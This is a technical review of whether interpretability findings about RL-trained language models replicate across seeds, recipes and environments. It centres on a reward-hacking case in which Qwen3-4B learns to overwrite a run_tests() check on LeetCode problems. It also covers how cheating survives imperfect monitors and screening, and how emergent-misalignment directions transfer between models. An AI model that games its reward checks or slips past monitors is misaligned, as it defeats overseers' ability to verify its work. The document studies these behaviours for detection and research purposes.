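# Seeds, environments and surface contrasts in mechanistic findings about RL-trained language models

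## Training runs, seeds, environments and the tools for looking inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by examining the numbers it computes internally. In reinforcement learning, a network attempts a task, an automatic check gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning on language models that have already learned to predict text, mainly to improve their reasoning, programming and conduct as assistants.

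The reward only approximates what the developer wants, and a model can sometimes earn it by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. Interpretability researchers want to know what such training changes inside the model, for instance whether a model that has learned to cheat now computes something that marks an answer as cheating. They usually have very few trained models to examine, often just one, and it is rarely obvious whether their findings would hold for another.

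*Steering RL Training*, a study posted online in December 2025, trained a model on programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. The model was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A function called run_tests() checks each solution. The prompt names this function but doesn't show it, and a solution that contains its own run_tests() replaces the real one. Before training, the model overwrote the tests or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. After training, it cheated successfully in about 79%.

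### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

Researchers call the model under training the policy. One step of training goes as follows.

1. The software draws a few problems, and the policy writes several answers to each. The answers differ because the policy picks every token (a word or a piece of one) at random, according to probabilities it has just computed.
2. The reward check scores each answer.
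3. The software compares each score with the scores of the other answers to the same problem.
4. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that training can change, so that the better answers become more probable and the worse ones less. Then the changed policy starts again at step 1.

Most of the studies that matter here use a version of this loop called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model with it, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the details: 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, with code scored by running it against test cases. The comparison in step 3 is a simple standardisation. If an answer has reward r, and the answers in its group have mean reward m and standard deviation s, its "advantage" is

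A = (r − m) / s.

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The formula also limits how much the policy changes by capping the gain from a large change in an answer's probability and penalising drift from a reference copy of the model.

How strongly a training step reinforces or discourages an answer depends on which other answers the policy happened to write for the same problem. If 15 of 16 answers to a hard problem fail and one passes by overwriting the tests, the cheating answer has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure has about −0.26. If eight of those failures had instead been honest solutions, the cheating answer would have an advantage of only 0.88, the same as each honest solution. If all 16 answers had failed with equal scores, every advantage would be zero and the problem would contribute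 nothing to that step.

The environment is the set of tasks, the wording of the prompts and the reward check. In the example, it consists of the LeetCode problems, the sentence that mentions run_tests(), and a reward check, which a solution can overwrite. Closing the loophole makes a different environment, and Qwen3-4B trained in that environment hardly ever cheated. The recipe includes the environment, the starting model, the algorithm and all the settings, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the number of answers per problem.

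The order of the problems can count as part of the recipe or the seed, depending on how it is chosen. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of 325 training runs on similar coding tasks, counts it as part of the recipe because the study compares deliberate orderings, such as easy problems first. When the order is a random shuffle, it belongs with the seed.

### What a seed fixes, and what it leaves open

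A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. A training program has several of these generators. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) lists those in Python, the numerical libraries NumPy and PyTorch, and the processes that load data. What the generators control varies from study to study.

In *WinDOM*, Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to click on the right element of a computer screen. They report that their three seeds differed in which 8,000 prompts the run used, the order of those prompts, and the random choices in the sampled answers, while the starting weights were byte-identical. In *DAGent* (2026), a study of agents that carry out research tasks, the seed set the order of the data and the starting values of the adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay frozen.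 Part of an adapter usually starts from random values. Both studies trained with three seeds but did not vary the same things, so readers have to check what "three seeds" covers in each paper.

Using the same seed twice also doesn't guarantee identical runs. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) comes out as 0.1. On the graphics processors that run language models, the order of additions can depend on how many texts the machine is processing at once, which the seed doesn't control.

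The company asked one large Qwen model 1,000 times to write about the physicist Richard Feynman, always taking the most probable token so that sampling added no randomness, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company used routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical throughout.

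That experiment measured a finished model generating text. Training also involves calculating how each weight should change, and one common routine for this sums terms in whatever order the processor's cores finish. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), which used GRPO to train a model on questions about time series, set seeds for prompt order and answer sampling but did not force the processor to use repeatable routines. According to the paper, a new run on another system may therefore end with different weights.

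Small numerical differences affect some architectures more than others. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) points out that a tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks are used, and so change the output considerably. Ordinary training can also be sensitive to small changes. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing a single bit in a network's starting weights led to a vastly different final model.

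### Why small early differences can grow

One reason to expect runs to diverge more in reinforcement learning than in training on a fixed collection of texts is that the policy generates its own training data. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the algorithm estimates each update from answers sampled from the current policy. Two policies that have drifted slightly apart therefore generate different answers, which lead to different rewards and updates, and the updated policies then generate the next batch.

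The coding example shows how much can depend on luck at the start of training. Each step used 256 answers. If every answer had the same 0.09% chance of containing an attempt to overwrite the tests, about a fifth of runs would contain an attempt in the first step, while a tenth would still have none after ten steps. This is only a rough estimate, because the real chances vary from problem to problem and some attempts fail. Once an attempt succeeds, its large advantage makes the next one more likely.

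Reward hacking can also spread beyond the problem where it began. Deng and colleagues built a simulator of this process in which rewarding a hack on one problem can raise the chance of hacking on others. They found that sampling more answers per problem can bring on widespread hacking earlier, which they attribute to the extra chances of finding the flaw.

Rounding differences can also feed back into RL training. The software that generates the answers and the software that computes the updates often round differently, so the updates use slightly wrong probabilities. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model without correcting for this, the reward collapsed partway through, but training went smoothly in a run where the two matched bit for bit.

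Two runs may still finish much alike, even if the model in one finds the loophole twenty steps later than the model in the other. How often this happens has to be measured.

### Directions, probes and interventions

As a language model processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In a model the size of Qwen3-4B, each list contains a few thousand numbers. One layer's activations for the last token of a cheating answer, for example, form a point in a space of a few thousand dimensions.

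A direction is a vector in that space that a researcher takes to stand for some property. The usual way to get one is to subtract averages. In the coding case the researcher would average the activations over answers that overwrite the tests, average them over honest answers, and take the difference:

d = mean(overwriting) − mean(honest).

A new answer's score is the dot product of its activations and d. A high score means the answer lies towards the overwriting side.

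A probe does a similar job, but its weights are learned. It is a simple classifier that takes activations as input and outputs, for example, the probability that an answer involves cheating. *Steering RL Training* used one to flag cheating answers while the policy was being trained.

Researchers often judge such scores by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three overwriting answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The overwriting answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AUROC of 0.1 means the scores separate the two groups well but in reverse order, which matters if a paper has claimed to know which way the direction points. Because the AUROC depends only on ranking, a high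 value does not guarantee that a cut-off chosen on one set of answers will work on another.

Unlike directions, probes and the AUROC, steering and ablation change the model's activations while it runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction d, replacing activations h with h + αd, where α sets the strength. A researcher could add the overwriting direction while the model works on ordinary problems and count how often it writes its own run_tests(). Ablation removes the component of h along d, replacing h with h − (h·u)u, where u is d scaled to length one. A researcher could ablate the overwriting direction in the trained model and see whether it stops overwriting.

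A probe can detect a property in a language model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. Activations reflect the text the model is processing, so when an answer contains a function called run_tests(), a probe can very likely detect that. In the LeetCode study, the researchers trained the probe on activations from the model before reinforcement learning. That model almost never overwrote its tests, but its activations on answers that overwrote them were distinctive enough for the probe to work as a monitor. A high AUROC in the trained model would therefore be poor evidence that training had created the signal, and no evidence that the signal drives the cheating.

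Evidence that a model uses a direction has to come from interventions such as steering or ablation. Steering can show that a direction is able to affect behaviour, but not that the model relies on it in normal operation, because a strong enough push along almost any direction will disturb the output. Ablation comes closer to testing reliance, but a null result is ambiguous because the model may also hold the same information along another direction.

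### Three limits on a single finding

Suppose a researcher trains the coding model once, collects a few hundred answers that overwrite the tests and a few hundred honest ones, and computes the difference between the two groups' mean activations. The resulting direction reaches an AUROC of 0.97 on new answers. The researcher reports that reinforcement learning gives language models an internal representation of cheating.

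The researcher has only one run, and with another seed the policy might have found the loophole later or exploited it differently. Models in the LeetCode study wrote test functions that returned immediately, checked only a few hard-coded cases, or printed results without checking them. A direction computed from a run dominated by one of these exploits may not match a direction from a run dominated by another. Sampling hundreds of answers does not show how much the direction varies between runs, because all the answers come from the same trained model.

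All the cheating also took place in one environment, where the model cheated by redefining one Python function. Deng and colleagues have a second environment in which the model cheats by memorising the example cases in the prompt, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a 2026 workshop paper, has one in which a medical chat model earns reward through flattery. Neither involves overwriting a test. The report therefore has evidence about only one of the three behaviours it calls "cheating".

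The two sets of answers also differ on the surface, because the overwriting answers contain an extra function definition and most of the honest ones do not. The direction may track that definition, or the length it adds, and a model that had never cheated might yield much the same direction from the same answers. Ten more runs would not rule this out, since the same extra function would appear in each comparison.

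## Deciding what would count as the same finding in another run

Suppose the researcher trains the coding model again with a new seed and looks for the cheating direction in the new model. The researcher finds one at layer 23, whereas the first was at layer 20. It separates the new model's overwriting answers from its honest ones with an AUROC of 0.91. Its cosine with the first direction is 0.4, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The researcher and a critic could disagree about whether these results replicate the first finding, because nobody decided beforehand which measurements mattered.

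### One model or a population of models

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks when a finding about one model justifies a claim about another. Trott defines a model instance as an architecture A with starting parameters θ and training data D. A study may aim only to describe one instance, or it may use that instance as a sample to learn about a population. For example, a study might list the attention heads that do some job in GPT-2 (heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones). That list may be enough for someone interested only in GPT-2, but it doesn't show which other models have such heads.

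Trott accepts that generalisation doesn't matter to someone who only wants to describe one model, but argues that researchers mostly hope to find mechanisms that many models share. Even if automated tools could examine each new model perfectly as it appeared, researchers would still need terms for how the results from two models resemble each other.

Those terms are hard to find because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Head 1 of layer 3 has no reason to do the same job in two models that started from different parameters. Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms might correspond:

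- Functional: the components do the same job, wherever they sit. A sample claim is "heads that do X occur in all these models."
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training, as in "heads that do X emerge after 2 billion tokens."
- Positional: they sit in a similar place, as in "heads that do X occur halfway up the network."
- Relational: they connect to other components in the same way, as in "heads that do X occur in the layer right after heads that do Y."
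- Configurational: they have a similar geometry, as in "heads that do X occupy the same region of weight space."

Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it, correspond across models in the first four ways. Trott considers function the minimal standard, and probably the only strictly necessary one. The other four add confidence and make differences easier to describe.

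### Same timing, different layers

Trott tried the developmental and positional comparisons on heads that attend to the token just before the current one. The models came from Pythia, a family of English language models with public checkpoints (copies saved during training). Trott used nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ran 16 checkpoints of each model on ten stories. For every head, Trott averaged the share of each token's attention that went to the previous token, and tracked the highest average in each model.

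This figure usually began to rise around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models, with only the training step as input, explained 95% of the variance. The heads' positions were much less consistent than their timing. At the smallest size, the heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and their relative depth matched poorly across sizes. Scoring the heads in another way changed the positional results but not the timing results.

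The agreement on timing is easier to reach than it looks, because any two curves that start low and rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly. Even the curves of different-sized models correlated at 0.95 on average, compared with 0.99 for seeds of the same size. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same pattern in a more complex skill, telling apart the senses of an ambiguous word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They scored a model by how well the distance between its activations for the two uses of the word predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were. All nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model improved sharply at similar points in training, and in each, attention to the clarifying word grew most between steps 1,000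 and 2,000. But the head that attended to that word most was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. A claim about the skill and its timing would therefore have held in all nine seeds, but would have failed in about half of them if it had also named the layer.

Rivière and Trott also disabled heads in the main release of that model to test their function. Disabling two heads in layer 3 damaged the skill more than disabling two others in that layer. But when they inserted words, as in "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads mostly attended to "of", the word just before "lamb". Its function was apparently simpler than the original sentences suggested. They did not disable heads in the other seeds, so the evidence that all nine share a mechanism is limited to attention and timing.

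### Choosing the level of description in advance

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite this result in arguing that researchers should study how training produces mechanisms. They point out that most studies of circuits (sets of components that together carry out a task) examine a single model, and often a single checkpoint. A reader of a study on GPT-2 Small typically can't tell whether the circuit exists in GPT-2 Medium, in another seed or earlier in training. They want researchers to describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same across such changes. In their view, saying that neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects is too specific if the neurons involved keep changing. They also observe that studying a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treats whatever is specific to one seed as noise.

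Choosing the level of description for comparing runs after seeing the results is risky, because almost any two runs agree at some level. For example, two models may use different layers and heads, but both may still fit the description "a few heads in the middle layers".

The threshold a researcher picks can also determine whether seeds count as having circuits of the same size. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied five GPT-2-sized models that differed only in seed. They replaced the outputs of chosen heads with the outputs those heads gave on a different prompt, and looked for the smallest set of heads that carried the answer over. At one threshold for success, every model needed two heads, but at a threshold of 0.95, some needed two and others three. For seven larger models, they registered their claims beforehand and predicted how many interventions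 each would take. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, about nine in ten of those within the predicted number of interventions.

Researchers also need to know how much a method's results vary when it is repeated on the same run. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task. Repeated extractions from the same model, using fresh examples of the same kind, gave different sets of connections that did the same computation. If two extractions from one run share 60% of their connections, a 60% overlap between two runs is no evidence that the runs differ. Makou and colleagues recommend testing whether a circuit found in one condition works in another, which also suits comparisons between runs.

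### Runs that share a starting model

In reinforcement learning an instance is a run, and its description needs more parts:

run = (starting model, tasks, reward, algorithm, seed).

The starting model fixes the architecture and nearly all the starting parameters, and Trott's D no longer applies because the policy generates its own training data. The narrowest population a finding can generalise to is all runs of one recipe. Closing the run_tests() loophole changes the reward, which makes it a different recipe with a different population of runs.

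A common starting model makes runs easier to compare. When two models start from different random parameters, the thousandth number in one model's activations doesn't correspond to the thousandth in the other's, so researchers have to compare them indirectly. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter to the task. They then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. A score of 1 means two models are indistinguishable by this test. On a task about indirect objects, the score averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families.

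Reinforcement learning runs from the same starting model begin with identical coordinates, and training seems to change them very little. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on LeetCode problems, with and without the ability to rewrite the tests. Before and after training, they computed directions for shortcut-taking, deception and awareness of being evaluated, using pairs of sentences unrelated to code. The cosine between the old and new directions was at least 0.99 for all three concepts. A researcher can therefore take a direction from one run and test it, unchanged, in another.

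A high cosine between directions found in two runs may reflect only the starting model they share. Suppose a direction has length 10 in the starting model, and each run adds a change of length 1, perpendicular to the original direction and to the other run's change. The cosine between the two resulting directions is 100/101, or about 0.99, even though training changed the two models in unrelated ways.

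In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data also misbehaves on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses a study in which a direction from one such model removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in models trained on other data. All of these models started from the same released checkpoint, so the convergence was among updates to a common starting point.

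A direction found in one run can also fail when tested directly in another. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, after which 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Ablating the model's own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating a direction from a version of the same model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. The two fine-tunes had different data and used supervised training, so the result doesn't show how often changing only the seed would have this effect.

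Transfer can also be partial. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning on one model gave a related model 28% of the gain from that model's own vectors in one pairing and 74% in another. Pass and fail criteria therefore need a minimum level of transfer.

### A worked example: "a reward-hacking direction at layer 20"

Suppose this finding came from run A of the coding model, and call its direction a. Run B has the same recipe and a new seed, and the same procedure applied to run B gives direction b. For comparison, the researcher builds placebo directions in the same way from pairs of concepts unrelated to the finding, such as formal and informal writing. The cut-offs below are illustrative, but the researcher should set similar ones before examining run B. A result between a pass and a fail is undecided.

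| Correspondence | Pass | Fail | Strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional: detection | a, applied to run B's answers, has an AUROC of at least 0.90 and beats every placebo by 0.10 | AUROC below 0.75, or a placebo does as well | Weak |
| Functional: causation | Ablating a in run B removes at least half as much overwriting as ablating b, and more than any of ten placebos | It removes less than a quarter as much, or a placebo does as well | Strict |
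| Developmental | On a fixed set of saved answers, the gap along a between overwriting and honest answers starts to widen within 10 steps of successful overwriting reaching 10%, as in run A | It starts more than 30 steps away, or never | Weak |
| Positional | b separates the answers best at a layer from 18 to 22 | The best layer is below 15 or above 25 | Weak |
| Relational | Of the five heads that contribute most to the direction in each run, at least three are the same, and resetting run B's five to the starting model's outputs cuts overwriting more than any of ten random sets | At most one is the same, or resetting does no better than the average random set | Strict |
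| Configurational | After subtracting the starting model's direction, the changes in a and b have a cosine at least half as high as two halves of run A's data give | The cosine is no higher than for placebos | Strict to pass, weak to fail |

Detecting hacking in another run is weak evidence of the same finding because, as with the probe in *Steering RL Training*, a direction may pass just by picking up the extra function definition, even in the starting model. Placebo directions rule out the possibility that any direction would pass. Wu and Tang's shortcut direction separated hacking answers from others with an AUROC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached only 0.51 to 0.57. The 0.91 in the opening example doesn't even show detection in another run, because it came from applying the new direction to its own run.

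The causal test is harder to pass, since removing a direction that merely registers the extra function should not reduce overwriting. Ablating b in run B serves as the benchmark, so if that has no effect, the result for a is undecided. The researcher should also check that the model still solves problems after the ablation, because a broken model would stop overwriting too.

For the developmental criterion, scoring the same saved answers at every checkpoint separates changes in the model from changes in what it writes. Wu and Tang found that the average shortcut score rose as hacking spread, but any direction that detects hacks will show this rise when the policy writes more of them. The criterion must also specify what counts as the start of hacking. In Wu and Tang's runs, attempts to rewrite the tests were common from the first step and mostly failed. They then receded, and successful hacking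 took over after about step 25, in all five seeds of both models. The start could mean either the first attempts or the later rise of successful hacks. Even a change that coincides with the chosen milestone is weak evidence, because much else in the model changes while hacking spreads.

Locating the result at layer 20 in both runs is weak evidence that the finding is the same, because both runs started with the same weights in that layer. A difference of a layer or two also does little to show that the findings differ, since each layer adds to the previous layer's output and neighbouring layers often give similar scores.

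The relational criterion follows Haseeb and Tahir's *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026). They fine-tuned one Qwen model separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, then ranked 368 heads in each resulting model by how far each head moved the original model towards the misalignment direction. The same three heads were in the top five every time. That overlap could reflect what those heads already did in the original model, so they reset each model's top five heads to the original model's outputs. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Each drop was larger than that from any of ten random sets of heads from the same layers. Transplanting the three shared heads' outputs between models restored 59% to 119% of their original effect on which answers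 a model preferred. The final tests used only nine prompts, but they are a good template for comparing seeds.

To meet the configurational criterion, the researcher computes all the directions from one shared set of answers, so that differences between the runs' texts don't count as differences between the models. Subtracting the starting model's direction removes the agreement that the runs inherited from it. Failing the criterion is less informative than meeting it. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors to reproduce what reinforcement learning had taught a model, requiring each new set to be perpendicular to all earlier ones. The first set reached 67.5% on a science test, and the eighth still reached 62.0%. Two runs could therefore yield perpendicular directions that have much the same effect, so a researcher who finds a low cosine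 should return to the causal test.

The researcher also has to decide in advance which rows the claim depends on. "This direction detects overwriting in other runs" depends only on the first row, while "this direction drives overwriting in other runs" depends on the second. A claim that training created the direction also requires a comparison with the starting model.

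## How much training runs differ when only the seed changes

Whether a different result in a second run is a failed replication depends on how much runs of the same recipe usually differ. If accuracy normally varies by five points between seeds, a three-point gap between two runs needs no explanation beyond the seed. Researchers have measured this spread for behaviour much more often than for anything inside the model.

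The problem predates reinforcement learning on language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences, but accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs where the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first.

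### Every untreated LeetCode run cheated, but the remedies were unreliable

*Steering RL Training* used three seeds for each condition. Each run trained an adapter on Qwen3-4B for 200 steps, using 992 medium and hard problems. A correct solution earned 3 points and a properly formatted code block earned 0.5. The researchers counted a run as hacked once a training step contained more cheating answers than correct ones. They then tested each model on 113 new problems, collecting ten answers to each. The test prompts used other names for the run_tests() function, so a model couldn't cheat just by repeating a memorised name.

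Every untreated run learned to overwrite the tests in about 80 to 100 steps. These models cheated successfully in 79% of test answers, and in another 14% they solved the problem but still overwrote the function.

Every run found the loophole, which is unsurprising because most had probably produced an attempt at it within ten steps. The exact timing is less certain and depends partly on how onset is defined. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step where at least half the sampled answers hack. The LeetCode criterion can be met earlier, because the untrained model solved only about 20% of the training problems. Deng and colleagues also argue for predicting a distribution of onsets for each recipe. In their coding environment, a model that hacked more before training didn't necessarily reach onset sooner.

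The results were less consistent when the researchers tried to prevent the cheating. They used a monitor to flag cheating answers, then either subtracted a penalty from the reward or left the flagged answers out of the update, which they call screening. They tried both methods with five monitors:

- a check against the real tests
- the same check with some labels flipped, so that it was right 90% of the time
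- the same check made right only 70% of the time
- a probe
- a language model acting as judge

There were 30 runs, with three seeds for each setup. Most ended with either almost no cheating or cheating in 40% to 60% of answers. Five ended with cheating in more than 20% of answers, of which four used screening and one used a penalty.

An average over runs that differ only in seed can fail to describe any of them. With the 90% monitor and a penalty, cheating averaged 15% over three seeds, but only one run had hacked. If the other two were near zero, the hacked run ended at about 45%. A researcher who ran only one seed would have had a one-in-three chance of concluding that the method fails, and otherwise would have concluded that it works. The probe was right only about 80% of the time during training, yet none of its three penalty runs hacked. That could mean the probe detects early signs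 of cheating, as the researchers suggest, but its results differ from the 90% monitor's by only one hacked run out of three.

The rewards help to explain why the outcomes split in two. A cheating answer that the 90% monitor caught kept only its 0.5 points for format, while one that escaped earned 3.5. On average, cheating therefore earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points,

compared with 0.5 for an honest failure. This held in all three seeds, so cheating was always worth more than failing honestly. In the run that hacked, a few cheating answers slipped past the monitor around step 50, and by about step 100 cheating made up 20% of answers. The seed probably decided whether enough of them slipped through early on.

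Screening has a similar weakness. If the monitor discards most of a step's answers, the few cheating answers it misses make up a large share of what remains, and cheating can take over within a few steps. The researchers saw each of these failures in only one or two runs.

Runs with inoculation prompting, which asks the model to cheat during training and drops the request afterwards, also varied widely. Some cheated little when tested, while others had learned the hack almost completely. Cheating fell to about 21% with a prompt that explained the test function in more detail, but the researchers ran that version only once, so the drop could be due to the wording or the seed.

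A plain run took about three hours on four H200 GPUs. Runs that also stored activations needed a fifth GPU and about three and a half hours, and cost about $60 each. At the same hourly rate per GPU, a plain run costs about $40, so running two more seeds for a condition would have cost about $80.

### Accuracy, format and length

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several large models to reason in Greek. They compared training corpora and recipes for weeks before checking how much the seed mattered. To check, they trained one configuration of a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model three times, changing only the seed. The seed set the adapter's starting values and the order of the data. The model answered the test questions without random sampling.

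| Measure | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Greek share of the reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 7.7-point range in accuracy was larger than any effect of data or recipe the researchers had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions. Two runs scored close together and one scored far lower, so the range may reflect an occasional failure rather than an even spread of scores. Formatting was part of the failure, since the low-scoring run often left out the answer line the prompt asked for.

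The repeated runs were supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written examples. The study also includes a round of reinforcement learning, but with only one seed for each of its four rewards, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning runs vary. In that round, the share of answers without the requested line fell from 24.1% to between 2.5% and 5.6% under three rewards, but fell only to 22.1% when the reward was random. All four runs started from the same checkpoint, so the 3% to 41% spread between supervised runs doesn't directly undermine this result. But they also shared a seed and a data order, and new seeds might have given different figures.

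All three supervised runs reasoned in Greek, but this is weak evidence of stability. The training examples contained Greek reasoning and the measure was already at its maximum, so it had little room to vary. Kirouane and Petrocheilos acknowledge this and offer reasoning length as better evidence, which was 132, 148 and 152 words in the three runs.

Relative to its mean, however, length varied slightly more than accuracy, with a standard deviation of 7% compared with 6%. Fine-tuning had cut the typical length from about 1,000 words to about 150, so a spread of 20 words hardly matters. But the accuracy effects were only a few points, smaller than the spread between seeds. Whether a quantity is stable enough to use therefore depends on the size of the effect a researcher wants to detect.

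Benchmark averages have varied much less in several studies that used GRPO. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with three seeds each. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks had a standard deviation of about 0.45 points across seeds at both sizes. In *QLPO* (2026), the standard deviation of a five-benchmark average was 0.5 points for one model and 0.7 for another. The three screen-clicking runs by Li Chen and colleagues differed by at most 0.9 points on any of their three tests.

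Supervised training is not always the noisier kind. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), three supervised runs of one recipe scored between 52.0% and 52.2% on trivia questions, while four runs of a different recipe scored between 66.5% and 69.9% on the same test. Researchers can't safely apply an estimate of seed variation from one recipe to another, even within the same paper.

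Models trained with different seeds can reach nearly equal accuracy but write answers of quite different lengths. In *QLPO*, the larger GRPO model's answers averaged 9,256 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,076 between seeds, or about 12%, and the smaller model's lengths varied by the same proportion. Interpretability researchers often average activations over a whole answer, and this average may differ between two runs because one model writes longer answers, even if both models process any given text in the same way.

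A comparison between methods is more reliable when it holds in every seed. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared GRPO with a modified version on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using three seeds. With one attempt per problem, the modified version was 0.1 points worse in the first seed, 1.0 better in the second and 0.5 worse in the third. When a problem counted as solved if any of 256 attempts succeeded, the modified version was better in all three, by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points. The main experiment used the second seed, which alone would have shown a single-attempt improvement that did not appear in the other two.

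Language models also differ in what they predict, even when they perform equally well overall. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of Pythia models trained from scratch with five seeds at each size. The models agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the", and much less on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, their predictions differed more after training than before it. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, the models' predictions grew less alike while each model got better at predicting text. Runs that start reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint share this earlier training, so they should differ less, though a test made up of common cases may miss the differences that remain.

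### Which weights change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning left roughly 70% to 95% of the weights unchanged, to within a small tolerance, in the models they examined. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model with two seeds, and each run changed 36.7% of the weights. Of the weights that changed in one run, 60.5% also changed in the other.

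If the weights changed in one run were independent of those changed in the other, the overlap would have been 36.7%. The measured overlap means that about 22% of all weights changed in both runs, about 14% only in the first, about 14% only in the second, and 49% in neither. The runs therefore overlapped more than chance predicts, but about 40% of the weights that changed in one run did not change in the other.

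The algorithm appears to have been Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), judging by the starting model and the preference data. DPO trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. Under GRPO, the policy generates its own training data, so small early differences can grow in a way they can't under DPO. GRPO runs might therefore overlap less. The comparison also involves only one pair of runs.

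Even for DPO, the overlap doesn't show that the two runs learned the same thing, because it measures only which weights changed, not whether they rose or fell, by how much, or with what effect. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained Tulu on mathematics answers instead of its usual data. Of the weights that this run changed, 67.1% had also changed in the run on the usual data, against the same 36.7% expected by chance. This overlap was higher than when only the seed changed, which suggests that some weights change easily whatever the model is learning.

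Later work traces this partly to how computers store numbers. Many models use a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains that a weight's stored value can't reflect a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight's size. At the paper's learning rate, a typical step moves a weight by about 0.000003. A weight of 0.02 needs a change of about 0.00008, or some 26 steps in the same direction, before its stored value changes, while a single step can be enough for a weight of 0.0005.

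In GRPO training of five models from three families, about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the stored BF16 values stayed the same. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small updates add up, so more BF16 values change over a long run. Smaller updates are enough to change the BF16 values of small weights, and runs that share a starting model begin with the same small weights. The sets of weights whose BF16 values change should therefore overlap by more than chance, even if the runs are learning different things.

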